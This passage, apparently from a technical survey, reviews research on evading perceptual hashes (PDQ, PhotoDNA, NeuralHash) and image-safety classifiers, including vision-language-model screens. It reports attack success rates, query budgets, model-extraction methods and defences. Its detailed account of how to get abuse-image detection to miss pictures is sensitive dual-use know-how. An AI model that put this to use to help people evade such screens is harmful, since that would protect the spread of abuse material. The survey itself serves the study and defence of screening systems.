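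PhotoDNA also relies on conventional image processing, but Microsoft has kept the details secret. Its code has 1,152 bits, which form 144 numbers from 0 to 255. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that Microsoft has not disclosed how it measures the distance between two codes or which threshold it uses. Earlier researchers recommended the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, with a threshold between 150 and 175. At 150, the 144 numbers in two matching codes can differ by about 12.5 each.

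NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn a picture into a list of numbers, and a fixed matrix to convert that list into 96 bits. Nobody chose the features by hand, so it is hard to say what any one bit represents.

Outsiders can compute all three codes. PDQ is open source, leaked software computes PhotoDNA codes, and researchers have extracted NeuralHash from Apple devices. In the experiments, "black-box" therefore usually means that the attacker doesn't know how the hash works but can compute the code of any picture as often as they like. A server-side filter doesn't reveal its codes, so these experiments represent an attacker who has either an on-device filter or a leaked copy of a server's hash.

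### Moving a code across the threshold

Evasion is easier than a forced match because the attacker can move a code more than the threshold T away in any direction, whereas forcing a match means bringing it close to one particular code. If the 256 bits behaved like coin flips, a random code would have less than a one in a billion chance of differing from a given code in 77 or fewer bits, so almost any direction leads to evasion.

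Jain and colleagues proved how small a change can achieve evasion in one case. They took pHash, the older DCT-based hash that inspired PDQ, and removed its last step, which rounds the result to bits. The hash of a shrunken picture x is then Ax, where the rows of the matrix A have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Multiplying by such a matrix never makes a vector longer, so a change δ moves the hash by

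‖Aδ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

The attacker must therefore change the picture by at least T to move the hash by T. A change of exactly T is enough if it uses only wave patterns that the hash keeps and doesn't push any pixel beyond black or white.

The largest threshold they tested was 1.6, for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The minimum root-mean-square change per pixel is then 1.6/32 = 0.05 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about 13 grey levels. A black-box attack that did not use A needed at most twice the minimum change for 96% of pictures. Knowing the algorithm would have reduced the distortion for those pictures by at most half.

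PDQ sets each bit of its hash according to whether a pattern's strength in the image is above or below the median. If the strength is already close to the median, a small change to the image is enough to flip the bit. An attacker can flip those bits first, but each further bit requires a larger change.

### Attacks with generous limits

Jain and colleagues ran their black-box attack against PDQ, two versions of pHash and two simpler hashes. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures in each of ten rounds, at three thresholds per hash. The attack succeeded on all 10,000 pictures for four of the hashes, and on all but one for the fifth.

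Most pictures took a few hundred thousand queries, and the limit was 8 million. At the largest thresholds, an average change of 0.10 was enough for 83.5% of pictures with pHash and 73.4% with PDQ. The researchers call such changes imperceptible, which seems generous because 0.10 is about 26 grey levels and could show up in a plain area such as a clear sky. They also acknowledge that PDQ required the most visible changes. But someone who wants to share a prohibited picture may not mind some visible noise if the recipient can still see what it shows.

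Jain and colleagues estimated how raising PDQ's threshold would increase the number of pictures it wrongly flags. They assumed a list of 100,000 entries and the 4.5 billion pictures that people shared on WhatsApp each day in 2017. PDQ would wrongly flag about 1 million pictures a day at a threshold of 70, about 130 million at 85 and about 1.6 billion, more than a third of the total, at 90.

Adding the altered pictures to the list would not help much either. When the researchers attacked the same picture 50 times from different starting points, the distance between the resulting codes was about equal to the matching threshold, so an entry for one version would often fail to match another. They also modelled a rule that flags a user only after several matches. It could not reliably separate offenders from other users, because altered illegal pictures were about as unlikely to match as ordinary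 pictures.

Struppek and colleagues attacked NeuralHash in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021). Using the network's gradients, they changed the hashes of the large majority of 10,000 ImageNet pictures with hardly visible alterations. Sometimes changing a single pixel was enough. But their main results count any change to the 96-bit hash as a success, so a matching system that tolerates a few differing bits would still catch many of these pictures. They could also make larger changes to the hash, and they showed that an attacker can force a match with a harmless picture.

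Prokos and colleagues attacked PhotoDNA and PDQ in 2023, using 30 pictures. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) reports that these attacks evaded PhotoDNA in 90% of cases, with about 30,000 queries per picture. Forcing a match took far more queries. It worked in 83% of cases against PhotoDNA, with 2 million queries, and in all cases against PDQ, with 600,000. The forced matches for PDQ changed the pictures by an average of 0.42, or 107 grey levels, so few people would have taken the results for ordinary photos.

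### Why Madden and colleagues disagree

Madden and colleagues concluded that all three hashes are notably robust, and that earlier studies had judged them too harshly by ignoring realistic limits. They allowed about 5,000 queries per picture and an average change of less than 0.1. They counted an evasion as successful only if at least 30% of the hash bits differed, because most pairs of unrelated pictures differ by more than that. A forced match had to differ in fewer than 10% of the bits, because many ordinary edits stay within that distance.

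The table gives the success rate of the paper's best attack on 100 ImageNet pictures, by hash and by the number of bits that had to differ.

| Bits that must differ for evasion | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 92% | 1% | 28% |
| 40% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

PhotoDNA was not robust to evasion even when two hashes could differ in up to 30% of their bits and still match. PDQ was robust, but only because the threshold was that high. A screen has one threshold for both evasion and forced matches. At 10%, the level that Madden and colleagues use for forced matches, it would miss 64% of attacked pictures with PDQ and nearly all with the other two hashes. Their finding on forced matches is better supported, because no attack succeeded within 5,000 queries, even at the 30% threshold.

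The results for PhotoDNA are also hard to apply to a real screening system, because Madden and colleagues compared hashes by counting differing bits. When one of PhotoDNA's 144 numbers rises from 127 to 128, all eight of its bits change, but the Euclidean distance barely changes.

Two studies report very different success rates for evading PDQ, and the number of queries explains most of the difference. Jain and colleagues allowed up to 8 million queries and evaded PDQ for 73% of pictures, with an average change of 0.10 at a threshold of 90 bits (35% of the hash). Madden and colleagues allowed about 5,000 queries and evaded it for 1% of pictures, at a slightly lower threshold and with about the same limit on distortion.

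The realistic query limit depends on where the hash runs. In 2008, Microsoft, Farid and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) asked for a hash that could process 500 pictures a second. At that speed, 5,000 queries take ten seconds and 8 million take about four and a half hours, so an attacker with a copy of the hash has no reason to stop at 5,000. Madden and colleagues chose their limit partly because their software was slow. On a server, sending 5,000 variants of one illegal picture would be reckless, and the server wouldn't return the codes that the attack relies on.

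Madden and colleagues add that an altered picture might accidentally match another entry on the list. Jain and colleagues tested this and found such matches rare at reasonable thresholds. The matches became common only with large lists and thresholds so high that the system would also flag huge numbers of innocent pictures.

Limits on average change can also exclude easy attacks. In a separate test without such a limit, Madden and colleagues applied ordinary edits that leave picture quality high. When evasion required 30% of a hash's bits to differ, no compressed or resized picture evaded any of the three hashes. Another common edit got at least 96% of pictures past every hash, without any queries. The edited pictures looked much the same to a person, but their pixel values had changed a lot. To fix this, Madden and colleagues suggest training a hash such as NeuralHash on edited pictures.

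They also proposed a defence. Slight changes to a picture already flip a few bits unpredictably, which spoils an attacker's estimate of the gradient, so they flipped another 10% of the bits at random. With the 30% requirement, this cut the attack's best success rate from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash. With the 10% requirement, the attack on PhotoDNA still succeeded every time. Random flips also affect genuine matches. If two codes differ in a fraction D of their bits and the screen flips a fraction q of the bits in one of them, the expected difference becomes D + q − 2Dq. At q = 10%, an exact copy differs by 10% instead of zero, so the operator has to accept larger distances.

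### Fewer queries with the help of language models

A query limit protects a hash only until someone finds an attack that needs fewer queries. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms* (Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues, 2026) automates part of that search by using language models to guide an evolutionary process, which repeatedly varies attack programs, tests them and keeps the better ones. The attacks were meant to force matches on pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, using 30 pairs of ImageNet pictures.

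Each program received a single score combining its success rate, number of queries and distortion, where lower is better. The best evolved program beat the best starting program's score by about 41% on NeuralHash, 38% on PDQ and 34% on pHash, but by only 8% on PhotoDNA. Krylov and colleagues report success rates similar to or better than those of earlier black-box attacks, with substantially fewer queries and less distortion.

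The 41% gain in score could come mostly from using fewer queries, so it does not mean 41% more forced matches. Thirty pairs are also too few to measure small differences in success rates. Still, the result suggests that Madden and colleagues failed to force a single match partly because of the limits of the attacks available in 2024, and not only because of the hashes themselves. Once a language model has found a better program, every later attack can use it, so this search, too, needs to be done only once.

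### PhotoDNA without its secrecy

Attacks on PhotoDNA no longer need to rely on queries. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) published the first mathematical description of a function that produced the same hashes as PhotoDNA for a large database of test images. They call it Alleged PhotoDNA because Microsoft has not published the original for comparison.

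The function turned out to be piecewise linear. Possible pictures fall into regions, and within each region the code is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. An attacker can therefore calculate which changes will produce a desired code instead of searching by trial and error. The code also depends only on the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, so pixels with clearly different colours can have the same effect. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, had already found that NeuralHash behaves almost linearly even though it uses a neural network, and used this to evade matching and to make different pictures nearly match.

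Deryck and colleagues used their description to alter pictures so that they evaded PhotoDNA but looked the same to a person. They also made different pictures share the same code, and gave harmless pictures the code of a chosen target. The attacks worked in 100% or nearly 100% of cases and took seconds or minutes on a laptop. Earlier attempts to force matches had taken hours on parallel machines and only brought the codes close together. The researchers could also recover rough shapes from a picture's code, although PhotoDNA's designer had described the codes as irreversible. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version now in use.

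PhotoDNA runs mainly on companies' servers, but this did not protect it. The function had to be reconstructed only once, and preparing each picture now takes minutes. An attacker can do this at home and upload the picture once, so the server receives no series of suspicious requests. The threshold is still secret, but the attacker can allow a safety margin. Replacing the hash would also be slow, because only organisations that hold the original illegal pictures can compute new codes for them.

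To force a match, an attacker also needs the code of a listed picture. They can take it from a list of codes or compute it from the picture, but possessing the picture is usually a crime. A server can guard such a list. Deryck and colleagues warn about plans to put large lists on every phone, because anyone who extracted the codes could target them without handling illegal material. A phone maker could encrypt the list, as Apple planned to do with the material for NeuralHash, but this would not prevent evasion.

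### Matches that nobody crafted

Two different pictures can also match without anyone altering them, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel call a natural collision. Natural collisions show how well a hash can tell pictures apart, though they do not help a particular attacker.

As in the birthday paradox, the chance of a collision depends on the number of pairs. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. N pictures form N(N−1)/2 pairs. With an ideal n-bit hash, each pair has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of sharing a code, so the first collision should appear after roughly 2^(n/2) pictures. For NeuralHash's 96 bits, that is 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion.

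Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel computed NeuralHash codes for 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces, which form 20.5 billion pairs. An ideal 96-bit hash would have produced about 3 × 10^-19 collisions. NeuralHash produced 12 between clearly different photos, the first after about 70,000 (2^16.1) photos. It produced none in an equally large set of pictures without people.

The 96 bits distinguish faces poorly because faces resemble one another. If a bit is 1 for a fraction p of photos, two photos agree on it with probability p² + (1−p)². This is 0.5 for a balanced bit and 0.68 for a bit that is 1 in 80% of photos. If the bits were independent, the chance that two codes match would be the product of these probabilities over all bits. On faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 in fewer than 35% or more than 65% of photos. This imbalance alone would lower the expected number of photos before the first collision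 from 2⁴⁸ to about 2^43.5. The rest of the drop comes from bits that tend to change together, so agreement on one makes agreement on others more likely.

Twelve collisions in 20.5 billion pairs is one in 1.7 billion, or about 1 in 2^30.7, so NeuralHash separates pictures of faces only as well as an ideal 30.7-bit hash would. PhotoDNA did little better, despite its much longer code. Because PhotoDNA codes are too long for different photos to match exactly, the researchers counted pairs within the two recommended thresholds.

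| Hash and threshold | Natural collisions | Photos before the first one | Effective length | Chance that a photo matches a list of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, exact match | 12 | 2^16.1 (about 70,000) | 30.7 bits | 0.06% |
| PhotoDNA, 150 | 1 | 2^17 (about 131,000) | 34.2 bits | 0.005% |
| PhotoDNA, 175 | 32 | 2^14.6 (about 25,000) | 29.2 bits | 0.16% |

The last column is one million divided by 2 to the power of the effective length. This assumes that both the list and the user's photos resemble the celebrity portraits, which are mostly frontal and vary little. A typical phone also holds pictures of food, documents and landscapes, which should match far less often. But blurring made collisions more frequent, and abusers often blur their own faces. With heavily blurred photos, NeuralHash produced 270 collisions, the first after about 3,100 photos. A newer version, which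 Apple has shipped on Macs since around the end of 2023, gave similar results for unblurred faces and over 1,000 collisions for heavily blurred ones. Apple reproduced the findings on NeuralHash and said it was looking for solutions.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel contrast their rates with a well-known estimate that PhotoDNA makes at most one false match in 50 billion. Farid gave this figure in 2019 without explaining how he arrived at it. If it refers to pairs of pictures, one collision in 20.5 billion pairs hardly contradicts it, because a single event is weak evidence of a rate. At a threshold of 175, though, the rate is one in 640 million pairs, which is far higher. If the figure refers to individual pictures, as the 2008 requirements suggest, the estimate is far too low. Even at the stricter threshold, about one portrait in 20,000 would falsely match a list of a million similar portraits.

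In the same experiments, the hashes missed many copies. Of 4,629 photos that the researchers regarded as duplicates of others, NeuralHash missed 64.7%. PhotoDNA missed 24.1% at a threshold of 150 and 17.8% at 175. These rates probably overstate how often the hashes miss true copies, because the researchers also counted separate photos with a nearly identical pose as duplicates. For NeuralHash, they accepted only exact matches, although Apple's plan also allowed close matches.

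*Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* treats false matches as the main challenge when PhotoDNA monitors large amounts of ordinary data, and does not test deliberate attacks. False matches and attacks call for different safeguards. Apple's engineers said that the company would act on an account only after about 30 matches. An innocent user with 10,000 portraits, each with a 0.057% chance of matching a list of a million, can expect about six false matches. If these are independent, the chance of reaching 30 is roughly one in a trillion. Photos of the same person look alike, so the real chance could be much higher, but the rule still prevents most natural collisions from harming anyone. It does much less against crafted collisions, because an attacker who can make one harmless picture match can make 30.

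### Hashes built or adapted to resist attack

Two recent defences guarantee that small changes cannot cause evasion. CertPHash (Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a new neural network and then proves mathematically how much change its codes can withstand. Operators who adopt it must replace their existing hash and recompute their list. DualShield, proposed in *Double Down on Defense*, works with an existing neural hash.

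DualShield has two parts. The first applies randomised smoothing to the matching decision, adding fresh noise to both the upload and the listed picture before each comparison. The second, hardening, slightly alters the listed picture before it is first published so that later copies of it will match more reliably. Only the altered version goes online.

The researchers tested eight hashes, including NeuralHash and two versions of CertPHash, but not PhotoDNA or PDQ themselves. They averaged the attack success rates over three limits on the total change.

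| Version | White-box success | Black-box success | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hash | 98.6% | 20.6% | not comparable |
| With smoothing | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
| With smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

The success rates behind these averages vary widely between hashes. With both parts of DualShield, white-box attacks succeeded in 20.6% of cases against NeuralHash and 43.7% against another hash, SimDINO. The success rate was zero against one version of CertPHash, but that version matched 100% of unrelated pictures in this test, which makes it hard to evade. Leaving it out raises the white-box average only to 13.5%, so it does not account for the overall improvement.

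The protection can also make ordinary edits more effective at evading the screen. For SSCD, another of the hashes, the share of edited copies that the screen missed rose from 0.5% to 23.6%. Someone sharing a prohibited picture would choose whichever method worked, so this offsets some of the gain against adversarial examples. Hardening also left visible changes in texture for some hashes.

The certified radius of about 0.3 must refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, because on a scale from 0 to 255 it would be less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Like the radius of 0.32 in the earlier smoothing example, it allows an average change of only about a fifth of a grey level in a 224 by 224 colour picture.

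Seven of the eight hashes have the same radius, 0.2993, which suggests that the test procedure set the limit. If every noisy comparison gives the same answer, the radius depends only on the noise strength, the number of comparisons and the chosen confidence level. For example, if 5,000 comparisons all agreed under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the radius would be 0.2993 at 99.9% confidence. More comparisons would increase the radius only slowly.

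The attacks were allowed total changes of 40, 90 and 180, at least 130 times the certified radius if both are measured on the same scale. For a picture of that size, 40 is an average change of about 26 grey levels, close to what Jain and colleagues needed for most pictures with PDQ. With this limit, white-box attacks on DualShield succeeded in only 0.09% of cases. They succeeded in 4.6% of cases at 90 and 30.8% at 180, but image quality fell sharply. No guarantee covers changes this large, so the low rates could partly reflect weaknesses in the attacks. Random noise makes gradients harder to estimate, and the researchers themselves call for tests with stronger attacks.

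Hardening cannot protect against illegal pictures that are already in circulation, because it relies on the attacker starting from the hardened version, and people who share abuse material already have the original. An operator could still put a hardened version on its own list, but the published results assume that the attacker has never had access to the original. The relevant figures for known abuse material are therefore those for smoothing alone, 43.8% and 18.0%. Hardening is better suited to a photographer or news agency that can harden pictures before publishing them and wants to detect copies later.

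Smoothing is also difficult to apply to illegal pictures. DualShield adds noise to the listed picture itself, but most platforms receive only codes so that they don't have to hold the pictures. An organisation such as NCMEC could compute codes for many noisy versions in advance. With 1,000 versions of each picture, a list of a million 96-bit codes would grow from 12 megabytes to 12 gigabytes. A server could store that easily, but it would take up a large part of the storage on many phones.

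## Experiments on image classifiers with and without access to the model

To fool a classifier, an attacker has to push a picture's score across a threshold, rather than move the picture away from a list of known ones. The easiest way depends on how much of the model the attacker can see. Researchers have measured white-box, transfer and query attacks, but rarely all three on the same classifier.

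### Following the gradient

In a white-box attack, the attacker looks for the change δ that increases the model's error most without exceeding a size limit ε:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from that label. The quickest attack takes a single step along the gradient. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Another kind moves the picture toward the nearest point at which the model's decision changes.

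Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *UnsafeBench*, tried all three on seven openly available systems for detecting unsafe images. Five are conventional classifiers. The other two, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, are vision-language models, which produce text from a picture and a written instruction. The researchers instructed these two to classify each picture as safe or unsafe, then altered the picture to reverse the answer. No pixel value could change by more than 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. The table gives the attack success rates on real-world photographs.

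| System | One step | Many steps | Nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 50% | 99.8% | 83% |
| MultiHeaded | 29% | 99.9% | 68% |
| SD_Filter | 40% | 100% | 95% |
| NSFW_Detector | 40% | 99.9% | 58% |
| NudeNet | 90% | 100% | 91% |
| LLaVA | 22% | 29% | 54% |
| InstructBLIP | 38% | 53% | 84% |

Random noise under the same limit changed at most 0.1% of the conventional classifiers' decisions, which confirmed the gap that theory predicts between random and deliberate changes. The many-step attack took at most 100 steps per picture, about as much computation as classifying a few hundred pictures. The rates combine evasion and forced matches, because the researchers attacked safe pictures as well as unsafe ones.

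Qu and colleagues concluded that vision-language models are more robust than conventional classifiers. On average, LLaVA still classified 73% of the altered photographs correctly and InstructBLIP 56%, compared with 30% to 51% for the conventional classifiers. But these averages include random noise, and a serious attacker would instead use whichever method worked best. That method succeeded in 54% of cases against LLaVA and 84% against InstructBLIP.

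Even these figures may be too low. The many-step attack and the nearest-boundary attack had the same limit on the size of their changes, so a thorough many-step search should succeed whenever the nearest-boundary attack does. Against LLaVA, the many-step attack succeeded only about half as often, which suggests that it did not find the best changes.

Most of the systems were easier to attack on AI-generated pictures. The success rate of the one-step attack rose from 50% to 69% against Q16 and from 29% to 53% against MultiHeaded. The classifiers tended to be less confident about these pictures, so the pictures started closer to the threshold.

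Qu and colleagues then trained LLaVA further on their own labelled pictures. Afterwards, none of the three attacks succeeded more than 7% of the time, or 12% on a separate set of AI-generated pictures. This is a surprisingly large gain for training that included no adversarial examples, and a stronger attack might undo much of it. The model also has 7 billion parameters, which take up about 7 gigabytes at one byte each, a lot for a phone. A compact phone classifier is probably closer to NudeNet, the only one of the seven that its developers trained from scratch instead of building on a large existing model. A single attack step defeated NudeNet nine times out of ten.

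### Getting gradients from an app's model

White-box attacks require a copy of the model that can calculate gradients. Models in phone apps usually come in a format that can run them but can't calculate gradients. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection this gives. They searched 173,905 Android apps from 2021 and 2022, found 674 that contained the most popular phone software for running neural networks, and obtained 244 models. Existing conversion software made only 16 of them usable for a white-box attack.

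The researchers' own method, REOM, converted 226 of the 244 models (92.6%). The other 18 used custom or outdated operations for which REOM found no standard equivalent. The converted model's output usually differed from the original's by less than 0.1% of the output range.

The 92.6% covers only models that the researchers had obtained, and they obtained a usable model from only about a third of the 674 apps. The collection included any model of the right format from any app, so it was not a sample of content classifiers. A phone maker's own nudity classifier may have better protection than a model in an ordinary app.

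To measure how much the conversion helps an attacker, Zhou and colleagues attacked nine general image classifiers for which they could find test pictures. They compared a direct attack, calculated on the converted model, with a transfer attack from a substitute model. Attack sizes refer to the total change to a picture, measured the same way as the certified radius.

| What the model classifies | Direct, size 0.01 | Substitute, size 0.01 | Direct, size 1.0 | Substitute, size 1.0 |
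|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 89.0% | 4.6% | 99.7% | 10.2% |
| Plants | 72.3% | 2.6% | 99.9% | 41.4% |
| Cassava diseases | 58.0% | 1.3% | 99.9% | 30.9% |
| Birds | 56.0% | 1.3% | 99.5% | 27.7% |
| Insects | 41.8% | 0.6% | 96.3% | 23.9% |
| Fruit | 2.9% | 0% | 99.6% | 4.0% |
| Skin cancer | 1.9% | 0% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Plant diseases | 0.8% | 0% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Sign language | 0.6% | 0% | 100% | 12.4% |

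The paper's best-known result comes from the first row, which is also the most favourable one. The success rate rose from 10.23% with a substitute model to 89.03% with the converted model, even though the second attack used changes a hundred times smaller. ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 classes, many of them nearly alike, so a slight change to the image is often enough to change the answer. For four of the nine models, the attack using the converted model and small changes succeeded less often than the attack using a substitute and large changes. A classifier that only separates nude pictures from the rest might behave more like those four.

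Comparing attacks of the same size gives a more consistent result. At a size of 1.0, the direct attack succeeded in at least 96% of cases on every model, and the substitute attack in 2% to 41%. The substitutes were also good, because Zhou and colleagues chose them by comparing their structure and weights with those of the phone model, and trained them further on suitable pictures. Someone attacking a server-side filter can't make that comparison.

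The larger size is also more realistic. In a picture with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, a total change of 0.01 can move only six values by one grey level. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round most of such a change away. A total change of 1.0 can move about 65,000 values by one level, which survives saving and is still almost invisible.

### One change for many pictures

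In the attacks so far, the attacker calculates a new change for every picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that flips a classifier's decision on most pictures when added to them. The attack on the linear model in the theory section is an example, because the change depends only on the model's weights and lowers every picture's sum by 5.9. In a deep network, the best direction for the change differs between pictures, so a shared pattern has to be stronger to work on many of them.

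Zhou and colleagues found that a universal attack requiring only the model's outputs worked about equally well on the converted models and the originals. They allowed a total change of 15, fifteen times the largest change in their direct attacks. For a picture with 150,528 values, that averages about 10 grey levels per value.

With a universal perturbation, nearly all of the attacker's effort goes into finding the pattern, which only has to be done once. In the formula F/N + c, that effort belongs to F, and c shrinks to the moment it takes to add the pattern to a picture. People with no technical skill could add a pattern that someone else found. But a phone maker that obtains a copy can train its next model on pictures that contain the pattern, so wide circulation also helps the defender.

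### Transferring from a substitute

An attacker who can't get the real model has to guess what it is like. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem when they tried to test commercial models and didn't know what data to train a substitute on. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, they designed an experiment to measure how much a wrong guess weakens the attack.

The researchers trained 72 models on three simple tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. The models differed in the source of their training pictures (Google or Bing), their architecture (one of three arrangements of layers), and the balance between the two classes (from 50:50 to 20:80). The researchers used every model as a substitute against every other model for the same task, which produced about 13,000 tests.

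Success depended most on whether the substitute and the target had the same architecture. When they did, the best attack, which was designed to transfer, succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the men-and-women task, but attacks had little success when the architectures differed. Strict limits on distortion do not explain the poor results, because Alecci and colleagues required an average structural similarity of only 0.4, on a scale where 1 means two pictures are identical.

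Simple edits that use no model, such as blurring, did better than the calculated attacks in about a quarter of comparisons, mostly where the architectures differed. The most effective edit, covering part of the picture with a black square, also damaged the picture the most.

Class imbalance in the target's training data made attacks easier in one direction than the other. When the data contained one man for every four women, attackers could easily make the target classify a man as a woman, but rarely the reverse. Prohibited pictures are usually rare compared with harmless ones. If a screen's training data reflects this, evasion should be easier than a forced match. The operator can reduce the imbalance by collecting more prohibited examples or leaving out some harmless ones.

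Using a different source of pictures made less difference, and the effect depended on the task. Attacks transferred best on the task where the models performed worst, with F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.95. F1 combines misses and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. Attacks transferred poorly on the easiest task, where the models scored 0.96 or higher. Three tasks are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, image-safety classifiers are likely to be vulnerable to transferred attacks. Conventional image-safety classifiers scored only 0.62 to 0.79 at detecting sexual content in the difficult pictures that Qu and colleagues collected.

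The experiment gives little support to the idea that small models are less robust. The largest architecture, with 132 million parameters, was the easiest to attack with images crafted against a different architecture, while the one with 11 million parameters was harder to attack this way.

An attacker's guess may also be better than a random one. Four of the five conventional classifiers in *UnsafeBench* build on the same public model, CLIP, so an attacker who started from CLIP would have matched much of their architecture. Transfer methods have also improved. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, recommends deriving many varied substitutes from a few base networks, which gives the attacker some of the benefit of a diverse collection without having to train each one. The near-failures of 2023 are therefore not a safe estimate of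 what a determined attacker could achieve today.

### What adversarial training buys

The most common way to harden a classifier is adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier experiment in *DUMB and DUMBer*, using nine versions of this training and about 130,000 tests. They measured the percentage by which the training reduced an attack's success rate, so a fall from 50% to 10% counts as an 80% reduction.

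The best version, which generated new attacks against the model during training, cut the attacks' success rate by up to 96.69% on the bicycle task. For attacks that had originally succeeded more than 60% of the time, it often cut the success rate by over 60%. Most versions barely affected accuracy on ordinary pictures.

However, adversarial training made the model easier to attack in 20.53% of all tests. In those tests, the attack success rate rose by an average of 36% relative to its earlier level. Nearly three quarters of them involved attacks that had succeeded less than 20% of the time before the training, so many of the increases were small in absolute terms.

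Marchiori and colleagues found that the failures were concentrated in tests where the attacker guessed wrong. Tests in which the data source matched but the architecture and class balance differed made up 32% of the failures, while tests in which everything matched made up 1.6%. The first group contains six times as many tests, so the gap in failure rates is smaller, with adversarial training backfiring in roughly 26% of tests in the first group and 8% in the second.

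The researchers calculated every attack on a substitute without adversarial training, so even when everything else matched, the attacker did not have the hardened model. Someone who extracts a hardened model from a phone can calculate the attack on that model directly. The 96.69% figure is therefore more relevant to a server-side filter, whose operator can keep the hardened model private, than to an on-device filter.

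Other experiments suggest that adversarial training has further drawbacks. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the same approach to five detectors of AI-faked media. Adversarial training helped when the attacker's data matched the defender's, but could reduce robustness when it did not. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained models make better substitutes for attackers to work on, because changes calculated on them fool a wider range of other models. A company that hardens its phone model and runs a similar one on its servers could give attackers a better tool for fooling the server model.

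### Searching by queries

An attacker who sees only whether the classifier flags a picture can still find the boundary between what it flags and what it permits. They start with a permitted picture and gradually change it to resemble a prohibited one, making sure it still passes. Then they try changes in different directions and keep those that bring it closer to the prohibited picture without being flagged. The first attack of this kind, published in 2017, needed over 100,000 queries to reliably find small changes that evaded the classifier.

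*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) measured several later attacks on an ImageNet classifier. The table shows how many queries each attack needed to find adversarial examples within the size limit for half of the pictures. It also shows how many of these queries the classifier flagged, meaning that it still recognised the class the attacker wanted to hide.

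| How the attack chooses its next change | Size limit | Queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random steps | total 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Measures the distance to the boundary in many directions | total 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Checks only whether each direction helps, first version | total 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| Checks only whether each direction helps, second version | total 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
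| The second version, with a limit per value | 8 grey levels per value | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| Reverses the change in whole blocks of pixels | 8 grey levels per value | 328 | 244 (74%) |

A total change of 10 in a picture with 150,528 values averages about 6.6 grey levels per value. The attack with the lowest query count, 328, treats neighbouring pixels as a block and needs no gradient. Estimating the gradient one value at a time would take 150,529 queries, and Jain and colleagues needed a few hundred thousand for most pictures when they attacked perceptual hashes.

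On a phone that classifies ten pictures a second, 328 queries take 33 seconds and 9,731 take about 16 minutes. An attacker with such a phone hardly needs to extract the model, unless they have many pictures to alter or need the changes to be very small.

### When a flag costs more than a query

Until 2023, researchers generally judged these attacks by their total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues argued that this is the wrong measure for a content screen, because the operator reacts to flagged pictures. A platform may let a user upload a thousand holiday photos without a second look, but suspend the account after a handful of prohibited ones. They proposed a cost with two parts:

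cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total and Q_flagged are the numbers of all queries and of flagged ones, c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter at the time, they estimated that a flag costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query.

At those prices, the earlier query counts are misleading. Every attack in the table had at least half of its queries flagged. The attack with the lowest total needs only 328 queries, but 244 of them, almost three quarters, are flagged, and the attacker loses dozens of accounts as a result.

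The attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more queries in total. Suppose the boundary lies at one of 1,000 points between a permitted picture and a prohibited one. Repeatedly halving the interval finds it in about 10 queries, of which about five are flagged. Moving point by point from the permitted end takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. The paper compares this to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall with only one egg to break. With two eggs, taking large steps first and then small ones requires about 63 drops.

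Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks on this principle and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The accompanying increase in other queries varied widely. For the block-based attack, flags fell by more than half while total queries rose two- to threefold. For the attack that measures distances, flags fell from 4,975 to 686, but the total rose to roughly 1.7 million queries per picture. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises this second kind of trade-off because earlier low-flag attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. It proposes attacks that an attacker can adjust to any relative weighting of flagged and unflagged queries.

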